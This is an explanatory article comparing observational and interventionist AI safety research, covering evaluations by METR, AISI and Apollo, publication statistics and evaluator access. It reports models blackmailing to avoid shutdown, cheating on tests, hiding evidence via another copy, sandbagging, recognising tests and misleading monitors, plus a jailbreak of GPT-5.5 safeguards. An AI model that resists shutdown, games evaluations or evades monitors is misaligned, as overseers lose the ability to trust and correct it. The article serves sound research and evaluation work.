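# Should AI safety research study models from outside or intervene in how they are trained, deployed and managed?

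## What are the two approaches, and where do safety researchers work?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The harm may come from misuse, ordinary malfunction, or a system that pursues something its developers never intended. Much of the field's technical work deals with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models.

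Safety researchers disagree about what their job is. Some think it is to find out what models can do and how they tend to behave, and to report that to developers, governments and the public. Others think it is to intervene by changing a model's training, release or safeguards, or the practices of the company that makes it. The choice affects who pays researchers and what they are allowed to see and publish.

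### How companies make and use a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's life into six stages, which overlap in practice. Researchers can do safety work at every stage.

Developers first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter it. Even at this stage, a safety researcher can intervene by removing examples that contain dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the strengths of the connections in its network) until the model has picked up the patterns in the data. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no particular training in how to treat a user.

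Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they let it produce outputs, then reward the good ones and penalise the bad ones. Most alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, happens at this stage. Some of it starts earlier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained base models on made-up stories about AIs that behave admirably, before any training on conversations.

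Much also goes wrong during reinforcement learning. Developers reward a model for completing a task however it got there, so training strengthens shortcuts along with skill, according to the journalist Harry Booth. His *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes a proposed fix. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, so people who study models have work to do long before training ends.

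Next, the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Some additions are for safety, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers without changing the model. Others let the model plan, use tools and carry out long tasks as an "agent", which raises further safety concerns.

Deployment means putting a model to real use, either externally, by customers or the public, or internally, by the company that built it. Internal deployment often comes first. In the field, "pre-deployment evaluation" means testing before *public* release, by which time the company's own staff may have relied on the model for weeks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in January 2025 that such testing is an inadequate framework for managing risk, since a model can be dangerous before its public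 release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know very little about internal deployment.

After release, developers watch how people use the model, investigate failures and update it. Companies now try to combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that if one fails, the damage is limited. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update on risk management calls this strategy defence-in-depth.

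### What researchers do and where they stand

Some researchers who observe models work for the companies that built them and some work elsewhere, and the same is true of researchers who change models. Debates about the two approaches often confuse what researchers do with who employs them, which makes it easy to assume that observers are outsiders and that people who change models are insiders.

| | Observing | Changing |
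| --- | --- | --- |
| **Outside the company** | An evaluator tests a model before release | A specialist firm helps debug training |
| **Inside the company** | A team audits its employer's model | A team rewrites the alignment training |

METR studied a model from outside when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to its raw chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. METR then gave the model software tasks to estimate how long a task it could handle, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model exploited bugs in the tests so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR (2026) did not consider any of its figures a robust measurement, but it still concluded from other evidence that the model could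 not fully automate AI research. External evaluation is testing of this kind, or review of a company's safety claims by people it does not employ. METR does it partly "to pilot third-party evaluator arrangements" (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

Goodfire is an outside firm that helps change models. It specialises in interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations, and sells tools for finding and fixing faults in models and their training. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire would send researchers to work at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the researchers will watch models during training, trace unintended behaviour and help improve alignment. Their findings go mainly to OpenAI's research team, and Goodfire says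 it will publish some over time.

Both inside examples come from Anthropic and concern the same fault. The audit took place in 2025, while the company was training its Claude 4 models. Kutasov and colleagues call it a live alignment assessment, Anthropic's first during training. It revealed, among other problems, that in fictional scenarios the models sometimes took drastic action against the people they worked for, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

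Researchers later traced the behaviour largely to a gap in the alignment training. It consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, so the models had little guidance on how to act when they had tools and a task. To change this, the researchers added conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and training exercises that mention tools. Anthropic credits these methods, along with more routine improvements, for better behaviour in its models since Claude Opus 4.5.

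Outside researchers can also review a developer's audit of its own model. For example, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy.

The line between inside and outside is less sharp than it looks in a table. Goodfire pays its researchers at OpenAI, but they have deep access to OpenAI's internal models. OpenAI's programme also includes three evaluation groups, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose people may see source code, training data and intermediate versions of a model, depending on the assessment. These embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work within a company for a time, with some of the access its staff have. IT之家 relays a report by The Information, an American news outlet, that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. If that sale had gone through, the same researchers could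 have done the same work as insiders.

It helps to ask separately who employs a researcher, what they can see, and whether anyone will act on what they find, because the term "outside" covers only the first.

### Changing a model in order to learn about it

Researchers often change a model to study it, with no intention of releasing the result. The most direct way to find out what causes a behaviour is to alter the suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes too.

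According to Fjelland and Strand's summary of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking argues that scientists have to act on the world as well as describe it, and that physicists have reason to believe in electrons because they can manipulate them, even if every current theory of electrons is false. His argument is about how people gain knowledge, so it supports altering AI models in experiments but doesn't settle what researchers should do about the models that companies release.

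*Steering RL Training* is a clear case of intervening to learn. The researchers trained a model from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download, in a setting where cheating earned reward. In every run they observed, the model learned to cheat within 80 to 100 training steps, and it then cheated 79% of the time in their evaluation. This let them compare remedies, including penalising each attempt that a monitor flagged as cheating and dropping the flagged attempts from training. The work did not require a frontier company's permission or change a frontier company's product.

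Goodfire's own research is in the same position for now. In November 2026 it published a method that uses signals from inside a model to reward the model for solving a task in the right way. Booth reports that Goodfire had so far tried the method only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. A good result at that scale is evidence about the technique, but it doesn't make any deployed model safer until a developer adopts the technique and it works on that model too.

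Anthropic's work fell on both sides of this boundary. Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* involved further training of Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models to see which training data reduced bad behaviour. These variants were made for research. But Anthropic also used one of the datasets, a set of scenarios closely resembling its blackmail test, to train two models it released, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. A technique can thus start as an experiment and end up in a product, sometimes within the same team. One would want stronger evidence at that point, because a bad result could affect millions of users rather than only waste some computing time.

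Here, "intervention" on its own means work intended to change what a company trains, releases or does. Altering a model's weights to test a hypothesis is closer in purpose to observation.

### How the field got here

Early technical work on AI safety was largely theoretical and took place mostly outside AI companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California worked on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner would make decisions. Paul Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), also as a small theory group. When MIRI began, there were no frontier language models to test, so researchers rarely had to choose between observing models and changing them.

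Meanwhile, AI companies developed their own safety teams. By 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind both employed safety researchers, some of whom worked together on training systems from human judgements of their behaviour. A later version of this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, became famous in 2022 for turning language models that were hard to control into polite chatbots. It is probably the best-known case of safety research changing a product, but it is an awkward example because it also taught models to flatter their users.

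Independent evaluators appeared at about the same time. ARC hired Beth Barnes in 2022 and set up a project, ARC Evals, to explore independent testing of leading models, according to the METR announcements excerpted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. OpenAI gave ARC early access to GPT-4, but ARC could not fine-tune it. The project became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. Earlier that autumn, it had promoted the idea that companies should publish policies on which risks they test for and what they will do about them. These policies are now called safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

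*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab*, an essay by a researcher about to join a company safety team, observes that most of the promising research programmes began outside AI companies, which adopted them once they looked useful. The essay's example is AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. AI control is the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers.

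More recently, outside researchers have also worked inside AI companies. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents, and in the autumn METR and Redwood each sent someone to do the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. The OpenAI programme that includes Goodfire followed in November.

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided on the big questions than an outsider might guess. They were most excited about research on interpretability, testing models through their behaviour alone, and governance. They thought the field's past mistakes included relying too much on theoretical argument and giving too much support to the leading AI companies. Nobody took part from MIRI, the most obvious group to answer the criticism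 about theory.

### The short case for each

There is a strong case for observing models first, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will do once people use it. Performance on tests before release is a poor guide to real-world usefulness or risk, and developers have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves, so someone needs to study the models, preferably someone who did not build them. Fixing models too eagerly is also dangerous. When Anthropic trained experimental models directly on scenarios like those in its blackmail test, the measured rate of misbehaviour fell, but the models did no better on held-out tests, which the team had kept out of training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason. It leaves the developer with about as much misalignment as before and a less reliable test for detecting it.

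Those who favour intervention can reply that reporting a fault doesn't fix it. Anthropic's audit of Claude 4 was valuable because somebody then changed the training, and the same project found other changes that did carry over to unfamiliar situations. An outsider's finding helps only if people at the company read it, believe it and act on it, and there may not be much time for that. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* also criticises the current method, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and try again, hoping their tests catch everything that matters. Goodfire would rather see what a model is learning during training and correct it then.

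Many researchers want both approaches but disagree about where additional researchers and access time should go, and about which sources of evidence developers should keep out of training. METR, for example, praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, because a model under that pressure may learn to hide its intentions. Goodfire is more willing to use its interpretability tools in training, and proposes reserving a different set of interpretability techniques for testing. METR also has a worry about future models that would apply to either policy. If bad behaviour becomes much rarer, an evaluator with access only to the finished model may be unable to tell whether training removed it or taught the model to conceal it.

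## How much published safety research deals with deployed systems?

Very little published safety research deals with deployed systems, according to two recent counts. Both teams used language models to sort thousands of papers by title and abstract. One team compared companies with universities, and the other compared AI safety with AI ethics, a neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that people can't appeal. Both counts have flaws, some of which make deployed systems look more neglected than they are. The number of papers on deployed systems is still small after correcting for the flaws that can be measured.

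### Company and university papers

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI or one of six American universities. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories.

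AI papers often have dozens of authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half the paper and half its citations. Counted this way, the companies wrote fewer generative-AI papers than the universities (1,527 against 3,578) but had more citations (119,845 against 78,858). The companies' influence on safety and reliability research came mostly from alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues treat as work done before deployment. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias.

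Citation totals can depend on a few famous papers. The dataset lacks the citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000. The rest of OpenAI's work in the sample had 17,709 combined.

In the study, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are shares of all the generative-AI papers, including those unrelated to safety. The figures come from searching titles and abstracts for words like "clinician", "phishing" and "hallucinations", so they would include a new hallucination benchmark that didn't examine any system in use, and would miss a study of real users if its abstract lacked the keywords.

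A footnote gives a more direct estimate. The team used two language models to identify which of the testing papers dealt substantively with issues after deployment, for example through usage logs, user studies or live monitoring. The estimated share was around 15–35%, split about evenly between companies and universities. This is rough, because both models left many papers unclassified, but it is well above 4%.

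### Safety and ethics papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covered more papers, all from conferences, to find out whether safety research addresses racial harm, especially harm to Black people. It started with 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics. A language model screened every paper, then a later version of the model reread the candidates and dropped those in which safety or ethics was only a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The safety papers hardly address racial harm. Eight mention race, and none names a Black community.

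Safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. Three topics make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (34.9%), red-teaming (19.3%) and alignment training (18.2%). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The model also recorded the methods and evidence in each abstract, and a paper could have several.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
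| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| A model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Fewer than 20 safety papers in six years drew on a deployed system, and fewer than 10 audited one. The corresponding counts for ethics papers were both about 200.

The mix of safety topics has also changed. In 2020, more than half of safety papers were about understanding models, mostly through interpretability. By 2025 that share had fallen to about a third, and 60% were about attacking models, constraining them or testing them for dangers. The 2020 share is imprecise because it is based on only 34 papers. Researchers who attack a model are usually trying to find out what it will do, so the change is not simply a move from observing models to changing them.

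### What the counts miss

Neither count measures how much safety research affects deployed systems, so researchers may be changing those systems even if the figure for them is low. Alignment training changes a model, often one that people will soon use, but researchers can do it without studying how people use the model. Anthropic's work on its blackmail problem changed models that people now use, but a classifier would probably file the paper under alignment training and automated metrics.

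The category definitions also skew the counts. Strauss and colleagues named one of their categories "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so an alignment paper counts as pre-deployment even if the work involved a deployed system. Silva and Oduro defined ethics research as dealing with harms "usually in systems deployed or deployable today", and they put the reliability of "narrow or deployed models" in a separate class. A paper about a system in real use was therefore less likely to be classed as safety research.

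The share of safety research that draws on deployed systems depends on what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that a project counts if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and argues that this view is in tension with how people in the field talk about AI safety. If one accepts the view anyway, the ethics papers are safety papers too, and pooling the two groups raises the share from 0.8% to about 3.4%, which is still small.

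A broader technical definition of safety would change the field's size more than that. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), counted robustness and explainability as safety. Silva and Oduro's dataset included 1,882 of that study's safety papers, but they had classified only 27.3% of them as safety. They didn't code most of the others for evidence, so nobody knows what share of this larger field draws on deployed systems.

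The biggest omission is probably work that never reaches a conference's main programme. Silva and Oduro left out preprints, journals, workshops, benchmark tracks and industry reports. Their dataset has only two papers on AI control in six years and eleven on tests for dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research and METR do a large part of their work on these subjects, so the numbers are probably low because much of the research isn't in the main conference programmes. Strauss and colleagues did collect papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they excluded system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models. Neither method would have counted METR's attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, which was a study of a system in use. No count of publications can include what companies learn from their own usage data but don't publish.

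The 0.8% figure is somewhat uncertain. Silva and Oduro compared their labels for topic, race and social harm with those of a second model, and one of them reviewed disagreements on the labels behind their main findings, but they report no such check on the labels for types of evidence. An abstract may also leave out deployment data that appears later in the paper.

Research on using AI agents for social good also includes few studies of real use. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) reviewed 112 papers on the subject. Only 28 reported any real-world test, and 5 of those were field deployments.

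### Why researchers study models more than their use

Conferences are part of the explanation. About 97% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's dataset appeared at machine learning and language processing conferences, where authors usually support a claim with a benchmark result. Ethics research also varies by conference. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, are about privacy, while those at specialist ethics conferences are spread across governance, participation and accountability.

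AI ethics and AI safety researchers also have little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller analysed the links among more than 6,000 papers and found that researchers mostly stayed within their own field and that connections between the two were fragile. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage in depth with the other field. Their safety papers included preprints from 35 research groups and individuals, so the conferences can't fully explain the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe ethics as having long dealt with tangible harms and safety as mostly trying to anticipate them.

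This separation can hide the side effects of safety work. Silva and Oduro point to papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. These were presented as ethics papers, mostly at conferences where safety researchers also publish, so a safety researcher who reads only papers labelled "safety" could easily miss them.

Limited access to data is another likely cause. AI companies hold the logs of what users ask, the reports of what went wrong and the internal measurements of how a product performs. Outsiders have only incident databases, old or heavily aggregated chat records, and whatever they can learn by testing a public product. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have good commercial reasons to withhold their data, because detailed logs could expose bias or manipulation and lead to lawsuits.

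Limited access can't be the whole explanation. If it were the main obstacle, companies should publish a much larger share of deployment research than universities do, and the figures above don't show that, though companies may do the research and keep it private. Ethics researchers also have no special access, yet they draw on deployed systems six times as often per paper as safety researchers. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, but some probably reflects what each group thinks is worth studying.

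Training and money affect that choice. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by funding (2.3) and finding participants (1.8). One interviewee lost the grant for a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Another estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper. Several junior researchers had supervisors who discouraged human studies, and one was quietly including such questions in what looked like an ordinary AI doctorate.

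Technical researchers favoured human methods less strongly than social scientists did, but respondents in every discipline wanted to do more human studies than they were doing, and they preferred field studies to laboratory ones. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, and they think people sceptical of human studies were less likely to take part. The true divide may therefore be wider. Human studies also overlap only partly with research on deployed systems, since a laboratory experiment has participants but no deployed product, and an analysis of server logs may cover a deployed product without involving participants.

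The field's institutions also matter. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, find the forums, follow the career advice given there and end up building language models at a company, while still reading safety papers on the forums. Donors who shared the community's concern with human extinction funded some of its growth. One was the FTX Future Fund, which operated for less than a year before it collapsed with Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own community, researchers escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

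People who enter the field this way plausibly care more about the next generation of models than about how customers use the current one. Strauss and colleagues similarly blame the shortage of deployment research on concern about existential risk, along with commercial motives. Neither account shows how many papers would have been different without that influence.

### Studying models before they do harm

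There is also a good argument for studying models first, because researchers can examine a model before it hurts anyone but can study a deployed system only once people are exposed to it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, while most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something. If the failure could be catastrophic, safety researchers cannot ethically run the system until it fails, so they have to rely on indirect evidence gathered beforehand.

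The survey by Bo and colleagues fits this reasoning. Respondents saw less advantage in human studies for future risks. One interviewee said safety researchers were trying to "front-run against hypothetical harms".

This argument is convincing for harms that would be sudden and permanent. It is weaker for harms that build up slowly, that a company could correct in time, or that appear only in use. It also does little to justify the 1.1% figure for studies of people, because researchers can recruit volunteers to try a system before its release. Bo and colleagues mention a case where testing with people sooner would have helped. Researchers in explainable AI spent years building tools on the assumption that people make better decisions when an AI system explains itself. Researchers then found, by running experiments with participants rather than waiting for a disaster, that explanations can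 make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions.

If safety researchers work mostly before systems are deployed, other people need to check their results, because real use may reveal a mistake too late. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. Researchers would have to provide stronger evidence when the consequences of being wrong are more serious. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is small, Navaie coded it alone, and a paper can't cite a replication done after its publication. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and a second coder, is under way.

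## How much can testing a model from outside tell us?

External evaluation can supply some of the independent checks that Navaie found missing. It can show convincingly that a model can do something, but showing that a model won't do something is much harder, especially when the model detects signs that it is being tested.

### Why an evaluator might only measure

Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said in March 2026 that the organisation's purpose is to make sure an AI catastrophe doesn't take the world by surprise. METR therefore assesses how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and does the research it needs to keep doing so as models change. Barnes wants METR to be boring, neutral and straightforward, and to "aim to explain not persuade".

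Barnes gave some examples of how this could help. Politicians may become much more willing to act on AI, and they will act more sensibly if someone has already worked out what the risks are. Outside experts may find problems in a company's safeguards that its own staff missed. Companies may also be more likely to disclose incidents and analyse them properly if a competent outsider is involved.

An evaluator has good reason to measure models without campaigning about them or repairing them. One that campaigned for a ban on frontier models would have a motive to find danger, and one that repaired models would end up evaluating its own work. People who disagree about AI policy can still use the same measurement if they trust whoever made it.

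In practice, studying models from outside is not completely separate from intervening. Evaluators have to decide which dangers are worth measuring, and if METR finds a flaw in a safeguard, the developer will probably use the finding to fix it.

### An evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines frontier models, often before their release. In December 2026 it published the results of a hacking test called Zero Energy, which simulates a fictional company's computer network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test in enough detail to trace each stage of an evaluation.

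Evaluators start with the claim they want to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards resist attack, and comparisons between models. Zero Energy tested a claim of the first kind, that models could take over a well-defended network without human help. Many of the hardest questions in AI safety are about a model's tendencies, meaning how it behaves when it could misbehave but nobody has asked it to. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test these.

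The evaluator then needs a suitable version of the model. A public model may refuse a hacking task because of its safeguards even if it is able to do the task, so AISI disabled the safeguards.

The next stage is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Results depend partly on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it recover from mistakes. They also depend on the budget. In an earlier AISI hacking test that OpenAI cites, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. A score from a small budget can therefore badly understate what a model can do. In Zero Energy, AISI gave the models a goal but no advice on how to reach it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4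 hours and cost $168.

Evaluators often lack the time for thorough elicitation. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio had four business days to test the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its release. A voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary.

Scoring in Zero Energy was simple: to succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Other tests have wrong answer keys, missing files, or questions whose answers the model saw in training, so their scores can understate or overstate a model's ability.

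Evaluators also have to read the transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, because a model can reach the right answer by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* used another AI model to search the transcripts of hacking tests for rule-breaking. Every model examined had tried to cheat in some runs. The researchers had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model working on it kept trying until it ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in its published results, though it can't rule out cheating that nobody noticed.

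Finally, the evaluator has to decide what the result implies about real use. Zero Energy had automated defences but no human or AI team responding to the attack, some standard Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Few real companies have a network like it, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The two statements are compatible, because the models could do better with better tools or a human helper, but the result doesn't show how often they would succeed against a real company with people defending it.

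### What each kind of access adds

An evaluator's conclusions depend heavily on what the developer provides.

| Access | What an evaluator can learn | What stays uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | How the product treats its users | Whether refusals hide an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past them | Why it behaves as it does |
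| Visible reasoning | Whether it mentions cheating or suspects a test | Reasoning it doesn't write down |
| Weights | What its internal computations reveal, and how further training changes it | How it came to be this way |
| Training records | What the developer rewarded, and what changed along the way | How it will behave in new situations |

The public interface is enough for some work, such as comparing released products. Test results also depend on the attacker's resources. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a single method that defeated them on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, then built a custom harness to apply it over long conversations. An evaluator who only typed in a few forbidden questions would have thought the safeguards were much stronger.

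A test by Apollo Research shows why visible reasoning helps. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, if it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the runs where it had a reason to sandbag, its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison runs. That suspicion may be why it performed honestly, so its correct answers are weaker evidence, though still some evidence, that it wouldn't sandbag when it didn't suspect a test.

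A model's reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has published an explanation, but plausible excuses in the reasoning may have led the monitor to miss violations. Models from the same family may also share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

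Unequal access makes it harder to compare companies. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while acting as assistants in a simulated AI company. They could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not GPT-5's, so they had less evidence about why GPT-5 behaved as it did.

With access to a model's weights, an evaluator can study its internal computations or train it further to bring out abilities that prompting misses. Other questions require training records. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes four claims that Apollo's team at OpenAI plans to examine. One is that training gave models no incentive to work against their developers' intentions. Apollo can't settle this from a finished model, which may have learned to hide bad behaviour. OpenAI has therefore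 agreed to provide training data, intermediate versions and records of changes made during training, and to let Apollo talk to the researchers involved.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had good access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the model did not stick to the task. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and its raw reasoning, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, a guide to setting up the Codex coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

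METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model could complete it half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check.

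The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is too harsh if the model could have done the task honestly but found a shortcut first. Counting it as success is too generous. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting range extended to more than five years of full-time work. A larger sample of the same kind would have helped little unless METR could also stop the cheating. Sol was an extreme case of an existing problem. Human review of cheating by an earlier model, GPT-5.4, had cut METR's estimate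 from about 13 hours to about 6.

METR still judged that Sol was not far more capable than other leading models and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the company being evaluated, which also had a contractual right to review the text.

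The failed measurement did reveal something about the model's tendencies. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that these faults had come to light, because if OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy deception, it has some chance of catching more dangerous behaviour, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI would notice other models that hide their faults badly, but weak evidence that it would notice one that hides them well.

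Some newer models may cheat less. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the security startup Gray Swan found cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, but 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan measured these rates in 25 scenarios of its own, so they can't show whether METR would now get a clean measurement.

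### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Evaluators therefore can't assume the model believed the scenario was real. This doesn't make almost all of the results worthless, because a model can consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently.

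Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to an effect on behaviour by using interpretability tools to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

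A 2025 experiment suggests that models look safer when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo trained two models to follow rules against covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. The rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention more often that they might be in a test. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when researchers removed such remarks from a model's reasoning and less common when they added them. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests, a problem that OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) acknowledges.

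A more recent OpenAI study found the opposite. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models followed warnings that appeared during a task, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex use. All six did better in real use than in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being evaluated in 57–83.7% of test attempts, depending on the model, but only 4.6–23.5% of real cases.

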